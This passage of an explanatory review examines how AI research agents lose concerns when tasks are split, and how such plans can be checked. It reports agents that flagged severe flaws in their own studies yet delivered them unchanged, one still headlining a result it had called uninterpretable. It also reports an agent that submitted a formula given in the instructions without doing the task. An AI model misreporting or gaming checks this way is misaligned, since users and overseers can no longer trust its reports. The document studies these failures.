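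The researchers already knew the answers to nearly all the tasks in these experiments, so somebody had settled the goal and identified what mattered. MAKER, the expert's split and ACONIC all relied on such knowledge to succeed. Their results are strong evidence that decomposition can work when the handoffs contain what the workers need, but weak evidence that a model can work out what the workers need for a messy problem. The financial analysis tasks are closer to ordinary research, and the gain there is encouraging for questions that divide into separate lines of inquiry.

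Researchers could use DeepPlanning's trips to test more directly what splitting loses. They could give the same trips and the same amount of computation to a single agent and to a team with one worker for each day, then compare mistakes within a day, such as arriving at a closed museum, with mistakes that involve the whole trip, such as exceeding the budget. If the team did worse mainly on the second kind, splitting would be the likely cause. The test would still cover only constraints that somebody had put into the request or the database.

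## Failure studies of research agents at work

People usually give research agents questions with no agreed answer, so researchers look for failures in the records of each run, including the plan, briefs, searches and drafts.

### One run, from request to report

Suppose a city asks the research agent that Anthropic described in June 2025 how to prepare for hotter summers. Air conditioning protects people from heat, but if everyone uses it during a heatwave, the power may fail when they need it most. The agent's answer should address this risk, but because it involves housing, health and energy, the agent could easily miss it if it researches each topic separately.

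The lead agent keeps its plan in a separate memory because the system cuts off the agent's context at 200,000 tokens. If electricity comes up early but the agent leaves it out of the plan, that idea may be lost by the time the agent writes the report.

The lead agent also decides how many subagents to create. Early versions sometimes created 50 for a simple query, so Anthropic added rules to the instructions: one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Extra subagents let the system read more, but dividing the work further also creates more chances for a concern to be left out of every subagent's task.

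Suppose a lead agent asks one subagent how other cities protect residents during heatwaves, and asks another for forecasts of electricity demand. The first reports that air conditioning saves lives. The second reports that the grid can meet the forecast demand, but leaves out that the forecast assumes no increase in air conditioning. Both reports are accurate, and the lead agent has no reason to see a conflict between them.

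A subagent can also miss the concern because of the sources it picks. Anthropic's testers noticed that early agents favored content farms (websites that publish large amounts of text to attract search traffic) over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers.

When the lead agent has enough material, a separate citation agent matches the report's claims to sources. This can reveal unsupported claims, but not that the report should have mentioned the power supply.

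Some systems clarify the request before planning. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source research agent that first rewrites the request as a clearer goal, fills in missing constraints such as units and ranges, and points out possible ambiguities. This should stop an early misunderstanding from spreading, but if the model guesses wrongly what the city wants, every later agent may work from that guess. MiroFlow's answers also have separate fields for the conclusion, the evidence and any warnings, so a worker can record doubts.

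When users complained that Anthropic's agents were "not finding obvious information", the developers had to record whole runs to find out whether the search queries, the choice of sources or the tools were causing the problem.

### Two developers' advice

The day before Anthropic published its account, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an argument against systems of this kind. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines two subagents making a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The first, assigned the moving background, misunderstands and builds one in the style of Super Mario. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two parts.

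Yan argues that giving both subagents the original request may not be enough, because the request is often only part of a long conversation, and the lead agent may have learned important details while deciding how to split the task. He therefore recommends sharing the full record of the work. Even then, two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may still have different styles. He argues that every action involves small decisions nobody wrote down, and these can conflict. His default is a single agent that does everything in sequence, with another model to compress the history if it gets too long.

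Anthropic's best argument for splitting the work is that research is unpredictable. Subagents with separate contexts can follow different leads without one early finding shaping the whole inquiry. A single agent that starts with health might treat everything it reads afterwards as a health issue. Searching in parallel also cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 per cent. Some users said the system had found business opportunities they hadn't considered, although a single agent might have found them too.

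Neither company measured how often a concern got lost, though both had watched many real runs. Yan's example is invented, and he concedes that it may seem contrived. The two companies' advice conflicts less than it appears to, because Anthropic's subagents only gathered information, while Yan was mainly worried about agents that write code in parallel.

The distinction between reading and writing helps, but it doesn't remove the problem from research. If one subagent counts residents over 65 as elderly and another counts those over 75, each has made a decision that affects the other's figures. The lead agent might add the figures without detecting the mismatch.

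Both companies have since moved towards a middle position. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes single agents as effective for most business workflows. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that delegating side tasks in programming keeps their files and abandoned ideas out of the main agent's context, where they would slow its replies and raise costs.

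Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now uses teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. One agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58 per cent of them severe. To Cognition's surprise, the reviewer worked best when it shared no context with Devin. It had to work backwards from the code, so it could question things Devin had accepted, including mistakes in the user's instructions. Devin then used its fuller knowledge of the task to decide which criticisms to act on.

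This qualifies the earlier advice to share everything. A worker building one part needs to know about the other parts, but a reviewer may notice more without the builder's assumptions.

Cognition also lets a manager agent divide larger jobs among other agents, and it ran into problems similar to those in the city example. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and they assumed workers knew things they had never been told. By default, workers did not send messages for the manager to pass on to the rest of the team. Yan lists as an open problem how one worker can raise a discovery "that should change its siblings' work".

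### Eight hundred research runs

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined failures more systematically in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, using 100 tasks they prepared from published research in seven scientific fields. In 70 of them, the agent received a paper's background and research question, but not its method or results. The other 30 had a measurable target, such as the best published score.

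Eight models each attempted every task once, which gave 800 runs averaging 92 steps. In each run, a single agent planned the study, searched for material, ran experiments, analysed the results, wrote a paper and reviewed it. The study therefore shows how much can go missing even without delegation, though not what delegation adds to the failures.

Experts developed 45 failure patterns by reading complete runs, noting every failure they saw and grouping similar ones until no new kinds appeared. Another agent, based on Claude Opus 5, then examined all 800 runs. It could open the code, data and logs as well as the final paper, and rerun calculations. It wrote up the problems it found in each run, and a second pass assigned each problem to one pattern or to none.

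On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85 per cent of the patterns the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and the judge found about 81 per cent of the patterns the experts had marked. This is good agreement, but the figures are probably somewhat too high because the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the definitions.

The table shows the six patterns at the planning stage. In a qualified case, the judge raised the problem but did not treat it as established.

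| Planning failure | Runs where it was established | Qualified cases |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring something other than the real objective | 545 (68.1%) | 35 |
| An experiment that doesn't test the hypothesis | 420 (52.5%) | 87 |
| A hypothesis that no result could disprove | 357 (44.6%) | 69 |
| Frame-lock | 184 (23.0%) | 309 |
| A plan too ambitious for the time or computing power | 79 (9.9%) | 92 |
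| Repeating what is already known | 15 (1.9%) | 17 |

Planning failures made up 1,600 of the 12,712 established failures, or about 13 per cent. Planning may have contributed to more failures than that, because a bad plan can lead to several later failures that the judge counted separately.

The judge also had a quota, normally at least 28 problems per run, including at least three in planning. If a write-up fell short, the next attempt had to contain at least five more problems. The second pass could leave a weak complaint unlabelled, but a judge that has to keep looking will probably find more faults than one that can stop. Nobody applied the same procedure to papers by human researchers, so it is unclear how much better humans would do.

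### Frame-lock

Fei and colleagues define frame-lock as getting stuck in a narrow range of hypotheses and failing to explore other directions. It resembles the fourth kind of loss described at the start, framing the problem wrongly before splitting it.

In one case, the task came from a paper on how batteries wear out. The paper diagnosed the kind of wear by fitting a model to measurements of battery voltage, and judged the result by how well the model fitted. The agent, which used Qwen3.7-Max, found the paper and acknowledged that the method worked. It then chose a different question, how each kind of wear depends on the battery's operating conditions. It considered a data-based approach but dismissed it because it had no ready-made dataset, and built a simulation from physical theory instead.

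The agent expected different kinds of wear to dominate under different conditions, but in its simulation one kind, the loss of usable lithium, dominated throughout. The agent then looked for a similar switch between two processes within that kind of wear instead of going back to the original problem. Fei and colleagues describe the outcome as a reproducible experiment that answers "a question nobody asked". In its final review, the agent criticised a secondary result but did not ask whether the study had addressed the right question.

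That verdict is a little harsh. The agent's instructions left the method open, and the judge could see the original paper's results. The judge also had rules against crediting an agent with an independent finding if it had only read the source paper and repeated its conclusion, so following the paper closely could have drawn criticism too. The agent's behavior after its own prediction failed is better evidence of frame-lock, because it had a clear reason to reconsider the question and didn't.

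The same difficulty affects the most common planning failure, measuring the wrong thing. In one run, the original paper measured prediction error, while the agent compared how readily firms of different sizes adopted digital technology. The judge called this a mismatch with the true objective. But the paper's results were hidden from the agent, so in some of these cases it may just have chosen a different reasonable measure.

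Frame-lock had more qualified cases than any other pattern. It was established in 23 per cent of runs, and including qualified cases raises the figure to 62 per cent. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in labels that, like this one, require judging an agent's reasoning. Established cases ranged from 12 to 35 in 100 runs across the eight models.

These failures occurred even though agents on open-ended tasks had instructions to name at least one other way to frame the question and explain why they had rejected it. The battery agent considered an alternative, but an agent can evidently follow the instruction and then never return to the alternative. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the instruction helped.

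### Noticing a problem without acting on it

The most common pattern was for the agent to identify a severe flaw in its own work and deliver the work without fixing it, which happened in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5 per cent).

One agent compared a simple method of forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a more complex one. The simple method's error was 22.4 per cent lower, but the complex model had barely learned anything. The agent noticed this and called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4 per cent figure.

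The doubt affected every section that relied on the comparison, but the agent mentioned it in only one. An agent can therefore fail to carry a concern from one section of its report to another, even when it hands no work to another agent.

The instructions may have encouraged this. The agent was asked to add a review naming the weakest point in its argument, and to hedge its conclusion if the evidence was weak, but it was not asked to repair the study. The 82.5 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do if told to fix the problems they find.

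In another run, an agent divided its effort poorly. The task had six parts, and the final score was their average. After four attempts, one part scored −12.1, far below the others. The agent correctly identified it as the main problem and tried once more to improve it. It then spent its remaining effort on a part that was already going well, raising it from 0.38 to 0.79. That added only about 0.07 to the average, whereas closing a tenth of the gap on the worst part would have added 0.2. The agent thought it lacked the data to improve the worst part, and it may have been right, but it never went back to check.

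Fei and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and agent software. The study's design only weakly supports that conclusion, because it can't separate a model's weaknesses from those of its agent software. Six of the eight models used the same software, Claude Code, and no model was tested with more than one kind.

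### Fluent reports with missing details

Other studies evaluate only the finished report. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested research agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 70 management consulting tasks. Each task came with two to four files, many containing deliberate traps such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicted the text.

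An expert scored each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria. About 15 yes-or-no checks per task tested specific requirements. An acceptable report had to average at least 2.5 from the expert, with no zeros, and pass at least 80 per cent of the checks. OpenAI's agent met this standard on 15.7 per cent of tasks and the other two on 12.9 per cent each. On 45 of the 70 tasks, no agent produced an acceptable report.

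All three agents scored higher for staying on topic than for getting facts or calculations right. Format and accuracy were the two least closely related qualities, so polished formatting was a poor guide to whether a report's facts were correct.

The researchers had a language model sort the experts' comments into types of failure. It found a missing section in 57 of the 210 reports, calculation errors that spread in 96, and invented data in 81. These counts are rough, because a simpler program often sorted the same comments differently.

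Thirteen of the tasks tested something close to decomposition, because the agent had to work out which unstated quantities it needed before it could start the analysis. Anthropic's agent did best on these, with an average of 65.0 out of 100, but scored only 12.8 on the 18 tasks that required a complicated report structure. The scoring exaggerates such gaps, because a zero on any criterion reduced the report's whole score to zero. Still, the result suggests that finding the parts of a problem and delivering every required part are different skills. Newer models have replaced all three.

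In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used more everyday requests, such as comparing companies or finding government data. They wrote 203 tasks in Chinese and English and 4,014 criteria for judging the reports, about 20 per task. In August 2026 they tested 12 agents, each working alone. The best, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, met 63.4 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance. It averaged less than half on 41 of the tasks.

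Wang and colleagues observed that a fluent summary can cover the broad topic and still leave out requested names, figures, dates or sources. They call this a recurring failure but don't say how often it occurred. The overall score also doesn't distinguish missing details from wrong ones. Longer reports were not always more complete. One agent scored 49.7 per cent with reports of about 10,000 characters, while another scored 43.1 per cent with about 12,000.

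Some agents, again working alone, also used current information when the request had set an earlier cutoff date. A cutoff date is a cross-cutting concern because it applies to every search.

GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model sometimes asked the user a question instead of writing a report. No user was there to reply, so the run could end with nothing to grade. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure, which makes sense for a system that has to work unattended. But when a problem is messy, asking may be the right thing, and a benchmark that penalises it will favour agents that guess.

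### When a test can check the whole

Large teams of agents have had their most impressive successes on projects where the finished product could be tested. Yan mentions teams that built a 200,000-line web browser and a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. He points out that these projects had a simple success criterion that anyone could verify, which most real software lacks.

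A mathematical proof written for a proof checker has the same advantage. Suppose one agent proves a result only for positive numbers, and another uses it for all numbers. The checker will reject the combined proof, even if neither agent noticed the mismatch, and the team can try again. No agent has to remember the restriction, because the checker tests every link between the parts. The city's report on hotter summers has no such check. One section could recommend more air conditioning while another relies on a forecast that assumes no increase, and the report would still read well.

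Even a complete check tests only what someone specified. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people needed. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to learn from examples how to solve a type of equation. The instructions included the exact solution to one case, and the agent submitted that formula without looking at the examples. Its error was close to zero, although it had not done the task.

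### Which step was at fault?

Researchers who study traces must decide where each failure began, and often more than one answer is reasonable. In another of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent tried to reproduce a system that helps a robot grasp objects. To save computing time, it shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained the model for 12 rounds instead of the original 139. The system failed every test, and the agent concluded that the main hypothesis was false.

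The judge labelled this a planning failure because the plan needed more computing than the agent gave it. But a more careful analyst with the same plan and results would have called the test inconclusive. Since each problem receives only one label, the count records a bad plan and can miss that the worker was also weak. Conversely, if a good worker makes sense of a vague brief, the report may not show that the brief was vague.

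Failure rates are harder to compare when studies use different taxonomies. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues, covers agent teams working mainly on coding and mathematics. According to Fei and colleagues, it labels agents' conversations and its stages are phases of their interaction, so its categories don't correspond to research steps such as forming a hypothesis. Its figures therefore don't estimate how often research agents plan badly.

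Grading a finished report against a list can't reveal a concern that everyone who wrote the list missed. Judging the Seagate executives against their combined list has the same weakness. The experts who wrote the LifeSearch criteria first divided each request into smaller tasks, usually two to four. They also included requirements that a request only implied, which helps, but a report that raised something they had missed might earn no marks for it.

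Fei and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, both found that single agents lost many requirements, so a similar loss in a team's report doesn't show that splitting the task caused it. Researchers could test whether it did by giving the same open-ended tasks to single agents and to teams, as Kim and colleagues did with tasks that were easier to score, and comparing the traces as well as the results.

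## Ways to check a decomposition

Comparing teams of agents with single agents takes many runs, so a developer with one plan to assess needs a quicker way to tell whether the plan leaves something out. Most current checks compare the plan with a list of what it should contain, so they depend on how good that list is.

### Coverage ratios

Coverage is easy to turn into a test. A developer divides the number of aspects of the problem that the subtasks cover by the total number, and accepts the plan if the ratio is above, say, 0.90.

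If the flooded town's problem has 20 aspects and a plan covers all of them except the residents' wish to stay, the ratio is 19/20, or 0.95, and the plan passes. A plan that left out only the scheduling of a press release would get the same score, because the ratio counts every aspect equally.

The total number of aspects is also hard to know. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that lets small language models work as agents, where the same model splits up the task and does the work. If a model like this also listed the aspects, any it missed would be left out of both the number covered and the total. A plan that covered all ten aspects on the model's list would score 1.00, even if the problem had twenty.

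Some tasks do have a definite total against which coverage can be measured. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026), which is about moving code from one kind of database to another, measures coverage as the share of the original code's characters that remain after the split. A perfect score shows that every line reached some worker, but a worker may still lack other lines that its own lines depend on. The paper therefore recommends running the converted code to test whether it behaves like the original. A developer could similarly check that every sentence of a council's request reached a brief, but this check wouldn't catch the residents' wish if the request left it out.

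High coverage doesn't guarantee good results either. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of written instructions for an agent. Instructions by human experts covered 93.6 per cent of what a rubric required, more than any other set. The agent completed 10.0 per cent of new tasks with these instructions, 8.6 per cent with none, and 18.6 per cent with instructions that the researchers' system had derived from a recorded example. The agent's small model may have been unable to follow the experts' instructions, and the coverage score didn't measure whether it could.

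### Matching a list made by hand

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, wrote lists of subgoals for 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent might have to fetch a key and open a door. They then had Qwen-2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, plan the same tasks. They counted a subgoal as found if a line of the plan contained at least half of the subgoal's main words and came in the right order relative to the other subgoals.

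The plans covered 54.8 per cent of the subgoals on the researchers' lists. They averaged eight subgoals each, compared with about 3.6 on the lists, and an average of 5.3 of the eight matched nothing on the lists.

Some of these mismatches came from wording. The model tended to write detailed movements, such as "Turn left to face the wall", where the researchers would have written "go to the key". In a small follow-up trial, a program looked for keywords to decide when the agent had finished a subgoal. The program never detected a finished subgoal, so the agent stayed on its first one throughout.

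Word matching can also give a plan credit for saying the opposite of what's on the list. Suppose the flooded town's list includes "keep residents in district". A plan to "move residents out of the district" counts as a match because it contains two of the three main words, while a plan to "let people go on living there" contains none and doesn't count. A language model comparing meanings would probably avoid both mistakes, but the list itself may still be incomplete, like the combined list from the Seagate executives.

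A planner can also cover everything on a reference list by including everything it can think of. *A Controlled Candidate-Set Benchmark for Offline Satellite-Security Plan Decomposition* (2026) measures precision as well as recall to guard against this. Recall is the share of the reference list that the plan includes, and precision is the share of the plan's items that are on the reference list. If a planner receives 25 candidate steps, of which five are right, and copies all 25, its recall is 100 per cent but its precision is only 20 per cent. This works well when the reference list is complete. In a messy problem, precision also penalises a planner for raising a good concern that is missing from the list.

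### Model judges

A developer without a reference list can ask a language model to grade the plan. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HierFlow*, have a model propose several plans for a question and keep the one with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum:

*J* = λ₀*J*(dependencies) + λ₁*J*(coverage) + λ₂*J*(soundness) + λ₃*J*(searchability)

A formula calculates the dependency term, and a model judge supplies the other three. Coverage measures whether the subtasks are sufficient for the task, soundness whether their structure and dependencies are consistent, and searchability whether the structure is simple enough for the system to search for ways to carry out each part.

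Adding the scores lets a plan make up for poor coverage with high scores elsewhere. With equal weights, a plan that scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.9 on the other three criteria averages 0.8, which beats a plan that scores 0.75 on all four. A developer who cares most about omissions could set a minimum score for coverage.

The judge also has to notice what is missing from a plan that may look complete. Ought's human judges often missed gaps in the evidence, and GPT-5 rated its own supply-chain analyses highly for completeness although they lacked almost half of the factors in the human study. Li and colleagues tested their system on question answering, mathematics and programming, where a poor plan is likely to show up as a wrong answer, a signal that a council doesn't have.

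### Experts who revise a model's list

In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model draft a list of subtasks for each of 97 problems from a Chinese mathematical modelling contest for postgraduates. Each problem calls for a full report on an open-ended practical question. Experts checked whether each list captured the problem's objectives and requirements, and the researchers revised the list until it did. A model then wrote criteria specific to each subtask at seven stages of the work, from identifying the problem to analysing the results, and experts checked those too.

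An automatic grader using these criteria agreed with human experts much better than one using a generic rubric, scoring 0.673 against 0.012 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The grader with the generic rubric gave most reports between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, even when they had clear faults.

The comparison probably favours the specific criteria, because the human experts apparently also used them to grade the reports. It also doesn't test whether the lists were complete, because the researchers gave every model the finished list of subtasks and graded its report against that same list. If the experts had overlooked a concern, it would have been missing from the instructions, the criteria and the grades, and agreement could still have been high. Expert revision is a sensible way to improve a draft, but only someone who didn't work from the draft can test the result.

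### Rebuilding the answer from the parts

Researchers can check a decomposition without a list of aspects by testing whether the final answer can be reconstructed from its steps. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) had a model split mathematics and scheduling problems into steps and answer each step. They then gave another model the steps and their answers, but not the original question or the final answer, and asked it to work out that final answer. If it succeeded, the steps had kept what mattered.

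In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The steps tell the second model that nine eggs are left and that it should multiply them by 2 dollars, so it can calculate that she earns 18 dollars a day. If the steps had left out the price, the second model could not have calculated her earnings.

The second model recovered the right answer for 87.5 per cent of problems in a school mathematics set, 99.1 per cent in a set about dates and times, and 99.3 per cent in a harder mathematics set. However, the researchers had kept only problems that the first model solved correctly at every stage as they revealed more of the steps' answers. This removed 551 of the 1,324 harder mathematics problems. If the reconstruction test covered only the remaining problems, the 99.3 per cent figure excludes many that may have been difficult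 to split.

Reconstruction works because the researchers already know that Janet earns 18 dollars. For the flooded town, a model given the three teams' answers could easily combine them into a clear plan to store water upstream, relocate the residents and raise the road. The plan would be consistent with the parts, but nobody has a correct plan to compare it with. An and colleagues say that their approach suits problems with several reasoning steps and is less useful for open-ended tasks.

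A council could instead ask a model to reconstruct the original request from the briefs, then compare the reconstruction with the original. If the council wrote that residents should be able to stay and the reconstruction doesn't mention this, the briefs lost it. This check doesn't require a correct plan, but it can only detect the loss of things the council wrote down.

### Links between the parts

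None of these checks covers in detail how the subproblems affect one another. A simple addition, borrowed from the strategic choice approach, is to go through every pair of subproblems and record any link and the reason for it. Three subproblems form three pairs and twelve form 66, which a model can manage.

Li and colleagues use the links to measure how strongly a plan's subtasks depend on one another. They divide the number of links by the number of subtasks, then add a term for how unevenly the links are spread. Once work has begun, they add another term for the share of subtasks that triggered a change to the plan.

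The flooded town has three subproblems and three links, one for each pair. Every subproblem has two links, so before work starts the measure is 3/3 + 0 = 1. A planner that noticed no links would get 0, and the problem would look ideal for splitting. A low score can therefore mean either that the parts are independent or that nobody looked for connections. The last term helps only if a worker runs into trouble. When the council gives each team a fixed share of the budget, all three finish without difficulty, so nothing prompts a change to the plan.

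Comparing two decompositions made in different ways can reveal links that either one misses. Jiang and colleagues did this with recordings of people working at computers. From each recording, a model built one breakdown by goals and another by the order and repetition of the steps. When a person set up accounts for several users, the breakdown by goals treated each user as a separate goal, while the breakdown by steps showed one procedure repeated for each user. The system used evidence from the steps to change the boundaries of 64.5 per cent of the parts in the breakdown by goals, and evidence from the goals to change 21.9 per cent of the boundaries in the breakdown by steps.

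A recording contains everything the person did, so the system could check it to settle disagreements. The flooded town has no such record, but a second breakdown can still raise questions. If one planner divides the problem by department and another by the people affected, the second planner will probably include a heading for the residents. The council can then ask which department is responsible for whether residents stay.

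### Estimating what nobody listed

Two independent lists can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspectors had overlooked. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that a team can use the estimate to decide whether to inspect a document again.

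Suppose one planner lists 12 concerns about the flooded town, another lists 10, and eight appear on both lists. The second planner found eight of the first planner's 12, or two-thirds. If the planners worked independently and every concern was equally easy to find, the second planner probably found about two-thirds of all the concerns. Since 10 is two-thirds of 15, there are about 15 in total. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* gives the general formula:

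estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) / number on both = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different concerns, so the estimate suggests that the planners missed one.

The result depends heavily on which concerns count as the same. If a stricter reader found only six matches, the estimated total would rise to 20 and the combined lists would contain 16 concerns, leaving an estimated four missing instead of one.

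Assuming that every concern is equally easy to find causes a more serious error. Suppose there are really 20 concerns, ten obvious and ten obscure. Each planner has a 90 per cent chance of listing any given obvious concern and a 10 per cent chance of listing any given obscure one. The expected results are as follows.

| | Obvious concerns | Obscure concerns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 10 | 10 | 20 |
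| On each planner's list | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| On both lists | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| On at least one list | 9.9 | 1.9 | 11.8 |

The formula gives (10 × 10) / 8.2, or about 12.2 concerns in total. By that estimate, the planners missed less than half a concern, but they actually missed about eight. Their lists look almost complete because they agree on the obvious concerns. Adding ten more concerns that neither planner could notice wouldn't change the estimate.

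*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* reports the same tendency in tests on real software, where the estimates were usually too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four. But in *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student project, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. They were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

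Using more copies of the same language model is unlikely to help much, because the copies share blind spots. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* that a research agent's errors in one run tend to recur in others. Giving the planners different specialities creates the opposite problem, because their lists overlap too little. In *QUARE* (2026), a system whose agents each write software requirements with one quality in mind, fewer than 8 per cent of two agents' requirements overlapped. If two specialists each listed 10 concerns and shared only one, the formula would give a total of 100, mainly because they were looking for different things.

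Wan and colleagues' data show how the method could be useful. Two members of their research staff separately listed the errors in failed runs of a research agent. On average, 63 per cent of the errors on one list were also on the other, which the researchers treated as fairly high agreement. The combined list had 555 errors. If the two lists were equally long, the formula gives a total of about 643, which would mean the two people together missed about 88. The true number is probably higher, since both worked from the same reference solutions and some errors are harder to spot than others. A council can best use an estimate like this as a warning to keep looking if it is high, since a low estimate is weak evidence that the list is complete.

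### Asking the people affected

The residents know things about the flooded town that no planner does, so someone should show them the breakdown. The question should be what is missing rather than whether anything is, because in Bond and colleagues' experiments, people added far more to their lists when they had first read that most lists are incomplete.

Midgley and colleagues also have participants record their stakeholder group, so evaluators can see whether complaints come mainly from one group. For example, 90 of 100 people at a meeting might be satisfied with the plan, while the other ten all live in the flooded district. The 90 per cent approval rate would leave out where those ten live, which is the most useful information.

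### Whole, parts and final answer

One check that doesn't depend on any list is to solve the task both whole and in parts and compare the results. When Srivastava and colleagues switched off decomposition in their system, average accuracy fell from 47.4 to 44.1 per cent with the smallest model and from 71.0 to 65.5 per cent with the largest. This is better evidence that splitting helped than a high coverage ratio would be. But the tests had known answers, and an average improvement can hide tasks where splitting lost something important.

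When a task has no known answer, the council can still compare the two results. If the undivided run recommends rebuilding the homes and the divided run recommends relocating the residents, someone should find out why. Even if the two runs agree, both may have missed the same thing.

A technique from An and colleagues can help find the cause of a failure. When a model failed a problem, they gave it the correct answers to the steps one at a time until it succeeded. The council could likewise tell the housing worker that the flood defence team has money left over. If the worker then recommends rebuilding, the original plan had failed to pass on a fact that mattered.

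The final answer also needs a review. Wan and colleagues built a system that summarises a research agent's run, picks out likely errors and writes narrow questions about them, such as whether a source supports a claim. Another agent looks up the answers, and a judge then accepts or rejects the result. The table compares this review with two simpler ones.

| Method of review | Wrong answers rejected | Rejections that were correct |
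|---|---|---|
| A judge that doesn't look anything up | 14% | 100% |
| An agent that checks the answer as a whole | 48% | 87% |
| An agent that answers narrow questions | 71% | 75% |

The narrow questions caught more wrong answers but also led to more rejections of right ones. They are a kind of decomposition themselves, so they have some of the same weaknesses. The system looks for suspicious claims and actions in the agent's run, but an agent that never considered the residents may have made no suspicious claim about them.

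A reviewer can reduce this risk by reading the original request and listing what a good answer should cover before looking at the plan or the report. This list may also be incomplete, but the planner's headings won't have influenced it.

### A proposed experiment: follow a planted concern

None of these checks measures how often splitting a messy problem makes a concern disappear. An experiment could do so by planting a concern in the material and following it through each stage. The design described here is a proposal, and its results are invented.

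She and colleagues used a similar approach for optimisation problems. They planted errors and omissions in correct descriptions and recorded each one, so they could measure separately whether a system corrected the errors and whether it solved the problem. Their test set had 1,128 errors in 414 descriptions. Their best system corrected 86.8 per cent of the errors but solved only 60.4 per cent of the problems. In 323 of the descriptions, at least one error could not be corrected without asking the user. The proposed experiment should avoid that difficulty by including each planted concern somewhere in the material, where a careful reader could find it.

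The researchers would write 100 messy cases, each with a request and a set of background documents. In the flooded town, one document might be a letter from a residents' group saying that nearly everyone wants to stay. The request would state that the council will follow the residents' wishes if the budget allows. Without that statement, the cheaper scheme could also be a reasonable choice. A second version would be identical except that the residents are happy to move. The right recommendation is the 40 million pound scheme in the first version and the 34 million pound scheme in the second. If the answers mention the residents but recommend the same scheme both times, they haven't taken the residents' wishes into account.

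A test could compare a system that divides each case among several workers with a single agent that uses the same model and handles the case whole. Both should get the same number of tokens. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* suggests measuring token use as a ratio: the tokens used for planning and subtasks divided by the tokens used in an undivided run. The tokens used to combine the answers should count too. If planning takes 20,000 tokens, three workers take 60,000 each and combining their answers takes 20,000, the single agent should get 220,000. It could use any tokens left after a first attempt to reread the documents or check its answer.

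People who don't know the study's purpose would then look for the concern at each stage. For simplicity, a concern never reappears in the invented results once it is lost.

| Stage | Cases that still contain the concern | Share kept from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Briefs | 60 | 75% |
| Workers' answers | 50 | 83% |
| Final answer, divided run | 35 | 70% |
| Final answer, undivided run | 55 | – |

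The divided run loses the concern in 65 cases and the undivided run in 45, so splitting accounts for a net loss of 20. The largest proportional loss is at the final stage, so a developer should probably start by improving how the system combines the workers' answers. In real runs, a worker might also find the letter without help from the brief, and the researchers should count those cases separately.

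A team might lose details of every kind, so even a net loss of 20 wouldn't show that cross-cutting concerns are especially vulnerable. The researchers should also plant a local concern in each case, such as a legal limit on the height of the wall, which matters only to the flood defence team. If splitting the problem led to a net loss of 20 cross-cutting concerns but only five local ones, that would be good evidence that links between parts are the main problem. They should also add some cases with no planted concern, to see how often a system invents one.

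This experiment would still test only for concerns that its designers had thought of and written down. Real concerns may be harder to notice, or may become clear only when people discuss the options. A model may also recognise a planted letter as part of a test if it is the only surprising document in the set.

### Who decides what is important

Many of these checks are more useful when important concerns count for more, but someone has to set the weights. An engineer can judge whether a forgotten drainage pipe would make the flood defences fail, but can't decide from engineering knowledge alone whether keeping a neighbourhood together is worth 6 million pounds.

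Midgley and colleagues argue that deciding which issues and people to include in an analysis is a value judgement. They recommend looking for conflicts over what to include, and for groups or issues that others have pushed to the margins. They also expect to learn more by judging a method against several criteria that matter to different groups than by asking only whether everyone finds it acceptable.

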